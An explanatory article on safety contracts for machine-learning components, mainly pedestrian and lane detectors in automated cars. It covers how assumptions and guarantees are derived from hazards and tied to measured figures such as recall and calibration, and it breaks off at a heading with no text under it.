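# Safety contracts for machine-learning components: how guarantees are specified and tied to measured properties

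## What a safety contract is and why learned components need one

A safety contract is a specification for one component of a larger system. It states assumptions, which are conditions on the component's surroundings, and guarantees, which are conditions the component's output must meet whenever the assumptions hold. Software engineers have written contracts of this form for decades, and since 2017 safety researchers have applied them to learned components. A learned component here is a model trained on data, together with any post-processing that checks or corrects its output. Most of this work concerns automated driving, and the usual example is a detector that finds pedestrians in camera images.

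A component is any part of a system with its own inputs and outputs, such as a car's camera, pedestrian detector, path planner or brakes. A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as a car holding its speed with a person in its path. The detector alone cannot hurt anyone. Missing a pedestrian matters a great deal in a moving car but hardly at all in a program that sorts holiday photographs. Safety is therefore a property of systems, as Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues (2015) point out in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, and what is relevant to safety in one system may be irrelevant in another. This is a problem for anyone who builds only a component, because they cannot judge its safety in isolation. A safety contract gives them a condition that the component's output must meet and records what the rest of the system has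 to provide.

### Contracts in ordinary software

The idea of a contract grew out of attempts to verify large programs piece by piece. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport's "Composing specifications" (1993) was part of this work, and is cited in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023). Bertrand Meyer applied the approach to software libraries under the name "design by contract", according to the history in *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015). Later authors extended contracts to systems that combine computation with physical parts, and to requirements about timing and probability.

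Contracts are attractive in practice because they let teams work in parallel, each relying on the others' guarantees before the others have finished. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) develops the mathematics for a project of this kind, in which separate groups design different aspects of one system.

For this to work, someone has to check that the contracts fit together. *Tool-Supported Safety-Relevant Component Reuse* (Sljivo, Gallina and colleagues, 2018) describes this check, which engineers call refinement. It applies to a system that has one contract for the whole and one for each component. The design is sound in theory if two conditions hold. First, each component's assumptions must follow from the other components' guarantees and the system's assumptions about its environment. Second, the components' guarantees must together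 imply the system's guarantees.

Contracts matter most when a company develops a component before it knows which system will host it. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, calls such a component a "safety element out of context". Its developer writes down assumptions about the host system, and whoever later installs the component checks them against the real host. Sljivo and colleagues give the example of a wheel loader with a separately developed component that automatically moves the loading arm to a preset position. The machine can drive at 70 km/h, but moving the arm is safe only below 20 km/h, so the design must disable the arm at higher speeds. This hazard would not exist on a machine that could never exceed 20 km/h. The component's developer cannot know which machine a customer will choose, and relying on a guarantee that leaves the speed assumption unstated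 could be dangerous on a faster machine.

Some assumptions must hold in every system that uses the component, while others matter only in certain configurations. Šljivo and colleagues call contracts with the first kind of assumption strong and those with the second kind weak. An algorithm's accuracy may depend on the physical properties of a particular machine, and a weak contract can tie an accuracy figure to those properties without ruling out other machines.

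### The safety case

Refinement compares specifications with each other, so it gives no evidence that the finished component behaves as its contract requires. Sljivo (2018) therefore argues in *Assurance Aware Contract-based Design for Safety-Critical Systems* that a reused component should come with its evidence and supporting argument. Cost is another reason, since Sljivo notes that this documentation often costs more to develop than the system itself.

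A safety case documents a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers often draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. The diagram starts at the top with a goal, which is a claim such as "the arm cannot move at high speed". A strategy below the goal explains how smaller claims support it, and the branches continue down until each claim rests on evidence, such as a test report. Notes at the side state the assumptions and the context, which in this example includes defining "high speed" as above 20 km/h.

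A contract divides the safety argument into three claims: that the contract correctly expresses the safety requirement, that the component meets its guarantees when the assumptions hold, and that the assumptions do hold in the real host system. A team that has established only the second claim, however well, still has no safety case.

### Why a learned component has no full specification

Programmers write conventional software from a description of the required behaviour, and testers check the result against it. Developers use machine learning largely where they cannot write that description. For example, no one can list the arrangements of pixel values that amount to a pedestrian. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) call "pedestrian" an emergent phenomenon relative to the pixels, because the concept exists at a different level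 of meaning and the individual values do not define it. The developer instead supplies training data, in this case many images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and the training procedure fits a function to them.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, points out that the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" does not specify which characteristics make a pedestrian, how far away or how hidden a pedestrian can be before the detector is allowed to miss one, or how many consecutive errors the car can tolerate before it does something unsafe. Burton and Herd use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification covers. They attribute it to the complexity of the environment, the complexity of the system, and the transfer of decisions from people, who understand the context, to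 a machine that does not.

The gap also affects testing. In a 2023 lecture, *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, Burton warned of a "specification paradox". If developers use data because they cannot specify the behaviour, it is hard to see how they can specify when that behaviour is safe, and test data from the same source may not help. For example, if a collection of street images contains no wheelchair users, a detector trained on part of it and tested on the rest could score perfectly and still miss every wheelchair user once deployed.

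A contract reduces this difficulty but does not remove it, because its writers still have to define "pedestrian". They need to specify only which outputs are acceptable for a given scene, which a human looking at the scene can usually judge, rather than how to recognise a person from pixels. They can also choose an easier requirement. One remedy in Burton's lecture is to require detecting all obstacles, human or not, so that the exact definition of "pedestrian" matters less. Another is to restrict the conditions in which the car may drive.

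### Harm without a fault

Traditional safety engineering focuses on failures. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, whether from random hardware failures or systematic errors such as software bugs. It assumes that the intended function is safe if the system works as designed.

A learned detector can miss a person even when the camera and processor work correctly and the code has no bugs. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards like this, which arise even though the system is free of the faults covered by a separate standard, ISO 26262. Its examples include a function that cannot perceive its environment correctly and an algorithm that is not robust to variations in sensor input, and it states that these factors are particularly relevant to machine learning. ISO defines the safety of the intended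 functionality as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". These can lie in the specification, such as when it omits wheelchair users, or in the performance of the implementation, such as when the detector is required to find wheelchair users but misses them.

An insufficiency can go unnoticed until some feature of the scene, which ISO calls a triggering condition, exposes it. Burton describes how this happens in a learned component. Limited training data or an unsuitable architecture leaves a weakness in the model. A triggering condition, such as low sun behind a pedestrian, then produces a wrong output. If post-processing does not catch the error, the component can cause the car to act unsafely.

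An experiment in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (2019), by Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, suggests how such a weakness might appear inside a network. They trained a small neural network on CityPersons, a set of street images with marked pedestrians, and searched it for feature maps (internal signals) that respond mainly to the lower half of the body. They then masked the lower half of each detected pedestrian in a test set of 383 images from Munich. The ten maps they list were active 80 to 85 per cent of the time on the original images and 5 to 25 per cent of the time after masking. A signal for legs ought to fall when the legs disappear, so the drop does not show that the detector missed the masked people, but it does suggest checking how the detector handles people whose legs are hidden. If it relies heavily on legs, a row of parked cars is a triggering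 condition, and an overall score on a test set could easily obscure the problem.

### The contract for a learned component

Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann (2017), in *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving*, examined how to argue that a driving function with learned perception is safe, and proposed contracts as the way to state what the learned part must achieve. The 2019 paper by Burton and colleagues turned the proposal into a formula. They began with the plainest possible claim of correctness:

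∀i ∈ I: M(i) = T(i)

Here I is the set of all possible inputs, M(i) is the model's output for input i, and T(i) is the correct output. The formula demands a perfect answer to every input, which no realistic detector will give and which safety does not require. A box drawn two pixels too far to the left is an error, but it harms nobody. They therefore replaced the formula with a weaker one:

∀i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

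This means that for every input i that satisfies the assumptions A, the model's output meets the guarantees G. This condition is weaker than the original claim because it covers only those inputs and tests only the output properties that matter for safety.

Many of a contract's assumptions come from the operational design domain, the conditions in which the makers intend the system to operate. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) describes this kind of domain by dimensions such as weather and lighting. Other assumptions concern the technical surroundings, for example the quality of the camera signal.

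A small contract for a pedestrian detector might look like this. The numbers are invented, but the form follows a requirement in Burton's lecture that detection be correct within a sequence of images and have limited error in position.

- **Assumptions:** it is daylight without heavy rain or snow; the car is travelling at no more than 50 km/h; the camera delivers ten sharp images a second.
- **Guarantees:** for every pedestrian on the road within 30 metres and at least half visible, at least one of any three consecutive images yields a detection; the box lies within ten pixels of the person's true position.

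The input i is then a run of three images together with the conditions at the time. It cannot be a single image, because the guarantee tolerates two misses in a row and forbids a third. Four inputs show how the formula works:

| Input | A(i) | Output | G(i, M(i)) | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon, 40 km/h, person 20 m ahead | True | Missed once, then found twice in the right place | True | Met |
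| The same scene | True | Missed in all three images | False | Violated |
| Night, 40 km/h, person 20 m ahead | False | Missed in all three images | False | Met |
| Noon, 70 km/h, person 20 m ahead | False | Found in all three images in the right place | True | Met |

In the night case, the detector meets its contract even though the car is driving towards someone it has not detected, because an implication is true whenever its first half is false. Narrow assumptions make a contract easier to satisfy but leave more for the rest of the system to handle. If the car may drive at night, another sensor has to cover the darkness, or the system has to prevent the car from setting off. Burton and colleagues assign this work to the safety case for the whole system, which must show that the assumptions are valid and that the guarantees are strong enough to prevent the hazard. In the fourth case, the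 detector found the person soon enough to satisfy its guarantee, but a car at 70 km/h may need more than 30 metres to stop.

Burton and Herd show where these elements go in a Goal Structuring diagram. The top claim is that the component fulfils its contract. Context notes give the required function and the tolerable failure rate. In their example, the component guarantees to locate hazardous objects to within 20 centimetres. One assumption note covers the operating environment and another covers the technical system around the component. The argument below this claim must show that the developers have found the component's insufficiencies and either reduced them or compensated for them elsewhere.

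Burton's 2022 version of the 2019 formula covers the whole learned component, including post-processing, instead of the model alone, so an error that post-processing corrects no longer counts as a violation. Burton also accepts that nobody can prove the condition for every input of a realistic system, and asks instead for a minimum probability that the guarantees hold. Engineers must infer this probability from evidence.

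### Measured properties are not guarantees

The evidence usually starts with a test on images in which people have marked the right answers. Suppose the test set contains 1,000 pedestrian sightings, counting each person in each image as one sighting. The detector draws 1,200 boxes, and 960 of them each mark a different sighting. Its recall, the share of sightings it finds, is 960 out of 1,000, or 96 per cent. Its precision, the share of its boxes that are right, is 960 out of 1,200, or 80 per cent. Low recall means missed people, and low precision means false alarms, which can make a car brake unnecessarily. Robustness is the degree to which the output stays correct under small changes to the input, such as sensor noise or a shift in the light. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence scores match the share of its detections that are correct. In a well-calibrated model, about 80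 per cent of the detections with a score of 0.8 are correct.

These figures don't show whether the detector met the guarantee in the contract above. The detector missed 40 sightings, and its recall is 96 per cent however those misses were distributed. If it missed 40 different people once each and found each of them in the next image, it may have met the guarantee on missed detections throughout the test. If it missed four people in ten consecutive images each, and those people were close and in plain view, it broke the contract four times. Herd and colleagues distinguish "performance", which covers figures such as recall, from "reliability", the probability that a component behaves correctly in a given situation.

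## From a system hazard to a list of guarantees

Engineers have to derive a detector's guarantees from the hazard before they choose what to measure, because recall alone cannot show whether the detector has met its contract. Burton sorts the guarantees that researchers have proposed for learned components into four categories: task, accuracy, robustness and confidence scores.

Functional guarantees define the task, including which objects the component must find and at what sizes and distances. Developers must decide whether a person on a scooter counts as a pedestrian, and whether the component must detect a person 80 metres away. Developers who leave these choices to a standard benchmark may get poor ones. Researchers usually score pedestrian detectors on the "reasonable" subset of CityPersons images. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) objects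 that a safety evaluation must not ignore people such as a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car.

Accuracy guarantees limit how often the component errs and by how much. They can also restrict the pattern of errors, for example by capping the number of misses in a row or by requiring similar error rates for different groups of people. Suppose the 1,000 sightings in the earlier test included 50 of children, and the detector missed 30 of those and 10 of the adults. Its overall recall would still be 96 per cent, but its recall for children would be 40 per cent.

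Robustness guarantees cover small changes to the input, and Burton includes images that an attacker has altered to fool the model. Such a guarantee is testable only if it specifies how large a change the component must withstand.

Guarantees about confidence scores require the model to be well calibrated, which matters whenever another component acts on the scores. Suppose a car's planner discards every detection that scores below 0.3. If detections that score 0.2 in a dark underpass are real people half the time, the planner will discard detections of people the car should brake for.

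Each hazard may need its own set of guarantees, and the sets can conflict. Lowering the score at which a detector reports a person makes it miss fewer people but raise more false alarms. If the car brakes hard for a false alarm, the driver behind may run into it. Burton therefore treats safety assurance as an optimisation problem that developers work through in repeated cycles.

### Deriving the numbers for a pedestrian detector

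The 2019 paper by Burton and colleagues gave a criterion for pedestrian detection with letters in place of numbers. The detector must find people X pixels wide and Y pixels high, even with C per cent of the body out of view, and there are limits on false alarms, misses, and vertical and horizontal error. The right values depend on the car. The illustrative contract in the previous section covered pedestrians within 30 metres of a car travelling at up to 50 km/h. That range is enough only if the car can stop within it, and the distance it needs is:

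R = v(n/f + t) + v²/2a

Here v is the car's speed, f is the number of images per second, t is the delay between detection and braking, and a is the deceleration. The guarantee is at least one detection in any n consecutive images. In the worst case, a person comes within range just after the camera takes an image, and the detector finds them only in the last of the next n images. The contract has f = 10 and n = 3, so detection can take 0.3 seconds. Suppose the planner and brakes take another 0.5 seconds to respond, and the car can brake at 6 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one.

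| Speed and road | Travel before detection | Travel before braking starts | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h, dry | 4.2 m | 6.9 m | 16.1 m | 27 m |
| 50 km/h, wet | 4.2 m | 6.9 m | 24.1 m | 35 m |
| 70 km/h, dry | 5.8 m | 9.7 m | 31.5 m | 47 m |

At 50 km/h on a dry road, the car stops with almost 3 metres to spare. On a wet road, it does not stop in time. The contract has a gap because its assumptions exclude heavy rain but not roads that are still wet afterwards. Its writers could close the gap by adding an assumption about grip, lowering the speed limit, or requiring detection from 36 metres.

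The formula also determines how many misses the car can tolerate. Each extra miss adds a delay of 0.1 seconds, during which the car travels 1.4 metres at 50 km/h. On a dry road, the contract could allow four misses in a row instead of two, but this would use up the whole margin.

Occlusion, where something hides all or part of a person, limits how early detection can begin. Suppose a parked van hides a pedestrian until the car is 20 metres away. At 50 km/h the car needs 23 metres to respond and brake, so it cannot stop in time even if the detector finds the person instantly. If part of the person shows earlier, a guarantee that covers people who are only a quarter visible might gain a few metres. Otherwise the car has to slow to about 40 km/h wherever a parked vehicle could hide someone until the car is that close.

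The limit on position error depends on how the planner uses the position. Suppose a single camera, 1.5 metres above a flat road, estimates distance from the point where a person's feet meet the ground. With a focal length of 1,500 pixels, feet 30 metres away appear 75 pixels below the horizon. If the detector places them ten pixels too high, the person seems to be almost 35 metres away, and a planner that waits until the last safe moment will brake too late. A sideways error of ten pixels at that distance is only 20 centimetres. The ten-pixel limit in the contract is therefore much too loose vertically for such a camera, though it may be adequate sideways. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, also tie the measure of position error to the safety goal, which led them to add a conservative post-processing step after the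 standard removal of duplicate boxes.

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, derived requirements for a car that drives in the UK in daylight and has a stereo camera taking 30 images a second. When the car is 50 metres from a crossing, its detector must find everyone on or within a metre of the crossing. It must not miss anyone in more than one image in five, and it must place each person within 50 centimetres of their true position. Anyone on or within a metre of the crossing counts as about to cross, which is the safer assumption but will cause some unnecessary stops.

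Gauerhof and colleagues give a reason for each number, but some of the reasons are weak. They chose 50 metres as the comfortable stopping distance from 60 km/h for a car that loses about 20 km/h each second. Such a car stops in three seconds at an average of 30 km/h, so it covers only 25 metres. It would travel 50 metres in three seconds without braking. The other 25 metres would allow 1.5 seconds for detection and response, but they do not derive the distance that way. They support the 50 centimetres only by citing an assessment that it leaves a sufficient margin.

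The limit on misses depends on the rest of the system. The detector may lack the computing power to find everything in every image, and the component that receives its output ignores changes that last a single image. If "one in five" applies to every run of five images, the detector can't miss someone in two images in a row. If it is an average, the detector could miss someone in 20 consecutive images out of 100, during which the car would travel 11 metres.

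### Tracing requirements through a lane-centring system

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides this kind of derivation into two steps. Engineers first specify what the component must do for the system to be safe, without referring to any learning method or metric. The 50-metre crossing requirement is one example from the guidance. Engineers then translate these safety requirements into requirements they can measure on the trained model, which must always include performance and robustness. Robustness is broader here than in Burton's scheme because it covers flooded roads and sensor failures as well as small changes to the input. AMLAS does not require guarantees about confidence scores.

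The requirements must concern outputs that affect safety. Misreading a 40 mph speed sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than misreading it as 70 mph, but an ordinary accuracy score counts each as one error. The acceptable error rate also depends on the surrounding system. In cancer screening, for example, it depends on how closely a clinician checks the output. If engineers find a new way for the model to fail, they have to reassess the hazards of the whole system.

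AMLAS does not prescribe how to get from a hazard to a number. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, attempt this for a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane on a US highway. The car is 1.8 metres wide, the lane is 3.7 metres wide, and the speed is a constant 31 metres per second, or about 112 km/h. A learned component finds lane markings in camera images. A tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the lane centre, and a controller steers. The requirements run through four levels:

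| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Whole car | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | Position error above 0.66 m for no more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour; no more than 0.94 s of extrapolation from earlier detections |
| Learned component | Limits on position error, false markings and missed markings; fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detection |
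| Trained model | Accuracy at least 0.889; recall above 0.910; precision above 0.995; average squared position error below 0.66 m |

The 0.66 metres comes from a calculation of the safe drivable area. The limits of 94 frames and 0.94 seconds imply a rate of 100 frames a second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels 44 metres.

Two of the same researchers, Hawkins and Shahbeigi, surveyed how engineers write such requirements earlier in 2025. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Shahbeigi, 2025) warned that traditional approaches may not suit machine learning. In the case study, for example, a conventional template yields a requirement that the detector send lane positions to the tracker whenever markings are visible, with no allowance for occasional errors. Shahbeigi and colleagues instead use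 a template that adds a metric, a threshold, the number of inputs over which the threshold applies, a probability of failure, and the confidence that the requirement holds.

Tracing the requirements also separated errors that a single score would combine. A false marking closer to the car than the real one is more dangerous than one farther away, because it is more likely to make the car drift out of its lane. One bad frame does little harm, but missing the same marking for over a second can shift the estimated lane centre. A faded marking can cause errors in many successive frames. If errors in successive frames were independent, a run of 143 would be extraordinarily unlikely even for a model that is wrong 11 per cent of the time.

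The derivation is weakest at the step from component to model. To account for errors that persist, Shahbeigi and colleagues describe a failure probability that grows exponentially, with a factor of 1.05, and must remain below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ over 143 frames. They conclude that the initial probability must be below 0.027, which requires an accuracy of at least 0.973. This does not follow, because a probability that starts near 0.027 and grows cannot end below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They then relax the accuracy requirement to 0.889, which allows 111 errors in 1,000 frames instead of 27. They cite safeguards elsewhere in the system and offline test results, but give no calculation.

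The limit on position error has a different fault. It applies to the squared error, which is measured in square metres, while the perception requirement is in metres. An average squared error of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, which is more than the 0.66 metres the requirement allows. Each requirement has a written justification, so a reviewer can find these faults, but the model's published figures do not support the failure rate at the top of the chain of requirements.

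Accuracy figures don't capture failures that happen every time a particular input appears. Shahbeigi and colleagues require developers to eliminate these failures, and to repeat the safety process if validation finds a reproducible one. They address robustness by dividing the operational design domain into parts, such as sunny and rainy conditions, and setting performance requirements for each part until the requirements cover the whole domain.

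### Accurate outputs that cause hazards

Engineers who derive guarantees only from possible errors will overlook some hazards, because accurate outputs can also be dangerous. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) classifies dangerous outputs by whether they are accurate and whether validation gave developers reason to expect them.

In one of their examples, a lane detector correctly measures the distance to a marking that road workers have removed but that still shows on the surface. The car then follows the old lane into the neighbouring one. The fault is in the functional guarantee, which should cover only markings that are in force. Tighter limits on position error would not help, because the measurement is correct. A limit on position error would be the right remedy if sensor errors made a valid marking seem farther away than it is, in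 which case the car might also leave its lane.

In the unexpected case, an unmanned aircraft has learned to avoid collisions by trial and error, with rewards for good outcomes. Banking left earns the full reward in many situations, but when two aircraft meet head-on, the rules of the air require both to bank right. If the learned component banks left while a human pilot obeys the rules, the aircraft may collide. Smith and colleagues suggest that better training and validation data can largely prevent the expected kinds of dangerous output. For the unexpected kinds, they rely more on detecting trouble during operation and on safeguards elsewhere in the system.

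### Graydon and Bate's objections

Each of these derivations started from a known host system. *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts* (Graydon and Bate, 2014) examines contracts written for components that developers intend to reuse, and argues that safety properties are hard to express in this form. Its example is software that estimates how much fuel a heavy vehicle has left. An error is dangerous only because the driver may run out of fuel, and some large vehicles can't be controlled without engine power. A developer who does not know the vehicle can only guess what the contract should contain.

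The developer also cannot list every assumption. People do not reliably notice everything their software depends on, and nobody can prove that a formal model has not oversimplified the world. Graydon and Bate conclude that whoever installs the component needs to analyse the safety of the actual system, even after checking the stated assumptions.

Evidence is also hard to reuse. The same source code, compiled for a different processor, may run at a different speed or contain new errors, so developers have to repeat many of the tests. Using a learned component with a different camera raises a similar problem. Gauerhof and colleagues require training images that represent the car's own sensors, partly because lenses distort images in different ways.

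Graydon and Bate still see a use for contracts, and propose that each one record how much confidence its evidence supports and whether it describes a confirmed property or only a design target. An engineer choosing a component could then use a rough estimate of its speed without mistaking the estimate for safety evidence.

In *Deriving Safety Contracts to Support Architecture Design of Safety Critical Systems*, Sljivo, Jaradat and colleagues derive contracts from a fault tree, a diagram that works back from a failure to the events that could cause it. Engineers turn the failure into a guarantee that it will not happen, and its causes into assumptions. This swaps "and" and "or" in the tree's logic. If a failure requires two events to occur together, for example, preventing either one is enough. Engineers can then check whether the contract covers every relevant cause in the tree. A contract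 that passes is complete only relative to the tree, and may omit any cause the tree omits.

Sljivo and colleagues' method also reduces the number of assumptions. Their example is an aircraft braking system that must respond to the pedals within 10 milliseconds. The original contract guarantees this only for a particular platform and compiler, and only if each part of the system meets its own time limit. They add a safety kernel, a mechanism simple and independent enough for engineers to verify rigorously. Here it is a timer that activates the emergency brake within 1 millisecond if no braking command arrives within 9 milliseconds. The timer's contract needs no assumptions about the rest of the system, but the braking system's contract must still assume that the timer and emergency brake are sufficiently independent of the normal brakes.

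This approach works well when a simple mechanism can detect the failure, as a timer can detect a late command. But a detector that misses a pedestrian may produce exactly the same output as it would for an empty road, so catching the error requires another source of information, such as radar. That source can also miss people, so engineers have to show that it does not tend to miss the same ones.

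### When a component meets the wrong contract

Testing a component against its contract cannot reveal cases that the contract omits. These omissions result from the semantic gap that Burton and Herd describe. A passenger wants the car not to hit anyone. Engineers translate this into a distance, a degree of visibility, a position error and a permitted number of consecutive misses, and at each step they may leave out a case that the passenger would have included.

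Some omissions are deliberate. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that pedestrians cross only at the crossing, so their detector could meet every requirement and the car could still hit someone who steps into the road elsewhere. Because they state this assumption, the engineers responsible for the whole car know they need to protect those pedestrians another way. The engineers have no such warning if the requirements leave out wheelchair users or removed lane markings because nobody thought of them.

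Hawkins and colleagues warn that training data is a poor substitute for missing requirements when the concern is rare events such as accidents, where developers need concrete requirements to test against. They recommend checking the requirements themselves, either by having domain experts review them or by simulating a system that obeys them to see whether it behaves safely. For the pedestrian contract, a simulated detector could miss people in exactly two images out of every three. If the simulation included wet roads, it would show that the car sometimes fails to stop even though the detector meets its contract. It would reveal a problem with wheelchair users only if someone had thought to include them.

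AMLAS applies these checks to the translation from component requirements to model requirements. It assumes the component requirements are correct and leaves the evidence for this to the whole system's safety case. Burton also considers it essential to argue that the requirements have no significant omissions, but does not develop that argument.

Burton expects that many applications will need a narrower scope before anyone can make a convincing safety argument. For example, the makers of a lane-centring system could exclude roadworks, so that the system would not have to handle removed lane markings. The car would then have to recognise roadworks early enough to hand over control or stop, and any learned component it used to recognise them would need its own contract.

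## How a guarantee is inferred from measured properties

Burton replaces the all-or-nothing contract with a minimum probability, which depends on how often each input occurs in use. Developers can't observe this probability directly, so they need to know which measurements would justify believing that the component reaches it.

### The probabilistic contract

Let p(i) be the probability that input i occurs when the system is in use. Take all the inputs that meet the assumptions and add up their probabilities. Then do the same for only those on which the component also meets its guarantees. The second total divided by the first must reach a minimum, AC:

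(Σ p(i) where A(i) and G(i, M(i)) hold) ÷ (Σ p(i) where A(i) holds) ≥ AC

M stands for the whole learned component. AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest tolerable probability that the component meets its guarantees when the assumptions hold. Suppose a fleet of cars encounters pedestrians a million times, and the assumptions hold in 900,000 of those encounters. If the component meets its guarantees in 899,100 of the 900,000, the probability is 0.999. An AC of 0.9999 would allow only 90 violations, so the component, with 900, does not meet the criterion. The other 100,000 encounters do not affect the result because the assumptions did not hold in them.

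A trained network normally gives the same output for the same image, so its probability of failure depends on which images the car encounters. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines a model's failure probability as the total probability of all the inputs it gets wrong. A detector therefore has a failure probability only for a particular use, and identical detectors in a city taxi and a rural delivery van could have quite different failure rates. Engineers use an operational profile to describe how often each condition occurs. This is an older idea from software reliability that *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) applies to neural networks.

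The criterion limits failures per demand, where a demand is an occasion when the component has to work. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) associates this measure with systems such as a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown, and failures per unit of time with systems that run continuously, such as flight control software. Converting between the two measures requires knowing how often demands occur. If AC is 0.9999 and a car encounters ten pedestrians an hour, a component that just meets the criterion will break its contract about once every 1,000 hours.

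The error rate that is tolerable in a component depends on the rest of the car. Patel and Jung (2026) explain in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* that ISO 21448 sets acceptance criteria for the whole vehicle. Developers can derive limits for individual components from these criteria, and Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) show one way to do this in *MTBF Model for AVs*. They start from an estimate that human drivers have a severe accident about once every 100,000 hours, and aim for a car that goes at least ten times as long between collisions. They estimate the collision rate by multiplying the rate of perception errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where such an error would cause a collision. For example, missing a vehicle ahead may do no harm if that vehicle is pulling away. Using recordings of traffic on German motorways,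 they conclude that the perception error rate must stay below 10⁻⁵.

The multiplication is valid only if errors and dangerous situations occur independently. They may not, because rain or snow that reduces visibility is more likely when the road is slippery (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021, *The missing link*). If the detector makes more errors in the conditions where the car needs longer to stop, the true collision rate will be higher than the product.

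### Day and night

Nobody can fully describe p(i) for a car on public roads. Burton therefore uses a measured failure rate in its place:

λ = (tested inputs where A holds and G fails) ÷ (tested inputs where A holds)

The component passes if 1 − λ reaches AC. The calculation counts every tested input equally, so it estimates the probability in the contract only if conditions appear in the test set in roughly the same proportions as in use.

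Suppose, to keep things simple, that the guarantee is to find each pedestrian in a single image, so that recall is exactly the quantity the contract limits. The detector's recall is 0.99 by day and 0.90 at night. The developers test it on equal numbers of day and night sightings, but 90 per cent of the sightings in actual use are in daytime:

- **Test set:** 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.945
- **Actual use:** 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.981

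If the acceptance criterion is 0.97, the test rejects a component that would pass in use. It is more dangerous to accept one that would fail. If 95 per cent of the sightings in the test set are from daytime, the detector scores 0.986, and a developer who relied on that figure would approve it for a fleet of taxis that operate at night.

The balanced test set is still useful, because it contains enough night cases for the developers to measure recall at night. But they should measure recall separately in each condition and weight the results by how often each condition occurs, instead of averaging over the test set's proportions. Salay and colleagues build this weighting into their safety argument, and suggest taking the frequencies from sources outside the project, such as weather records for rain and sales figures for vehicle colours. The weights here should be based on encounters with pedestrians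 rather than driving hours. If a tenth of driving hours are at night but the streets are then nearly empty, far fewer than a tenth of the encounters will be at night.

Even a correctly weighted average can meet the criterion while leaving people who walk at night with much less protection than everyone else. At 0.981, the detector still misses one person in ten at night, and those misses make up more than half of the total. Patel and Jung point out that a component that stays within a limit in every condition also stays within it under any mix of those conditions, provided the data for each condition resemble actual use. This is one reason to set a separate target for each condition. Herd and colleagues go further and write a separate guarantee for each situation.

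### Validation targets and the inductive step

ISO 21448 calls a value that developers use to argue that they have met an acceptance criterion a validation target. In Burton's notation, the developers choose a sample S of inputs that all meet the assumptions, and apply an evidence function E that turns the component's results on S into a number. The target is met if E(S, M) ≥ VT. E could be recall, or a score for calibration or robustness. One number is rarely enough, so the safety case combines several:

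E₁(S₁, M) ≥ VT₁ and … and Eₙ(Sₙ, M) ≥ VTₙ ⇒ind 1 − λ ≥ AC

The arrow marked "ind" stands for an inductive inference, whose conclusion can be false even when all its premises are true. Burton calls this inference a "leap of faith" and says the challenge is to find evidence that makes the leap as small as possible. To do this, developers have to show that the properties they measure correspond to weaknesses that can cause dangerous failures, and that their methods measure those properties accurately.

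Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, write the same inference as an approximate equality between the share of test samples that have the measured property and the probability that the component meets its guarantees in actual use. They call the lack of knowledge about the difference "assurance uncertainty". The two values can differ because the sample does not match actual use, as in the day and night example, or because the measured property is not the guarantee, which remains a problem even with a perfectly representative sample. Sampling error, which comes from the chance selection of cases in a finite test set, adds to both problems.

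Patel and Jung's experiments show how a metric can fail as a substitute for measuring the guaranteed property itself. They tested detectors that find cars in data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The system discarded any detection whose uncertainty score was above a threshold, which they chose to keep the average share of wrong detections among the rest below a limit. With a limit of 10 per cent and a threshold chosen in clear weather, the share was 9 per cent in clear weather and 17 per cent in rain. A standard metric for how well the uncertainty score separates wrong detections from correct ones rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856. A developer who monitored only that metric would have missed that wrong detections were more common in rain and were spread differently over the images. The rain data come from only 24 recorded scenes, which also differ from the clear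 ones in location and traffic, so the experiment does not establish how much of the change was due to rain.

A component can also meet a target in a way that makes the car less safe. When Patel and Jung tightened the limit to 1 per cent, thresholds carried over from another condition sometimes still met it, but the system then kept at most 29 per cent of the correct detections. Each correct detection it discards is a real car missing from the planner's input. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target, on missed objects. Burton's formula can include such a target, but it gives no sign when the target has been left out.

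### Misses that come in runs

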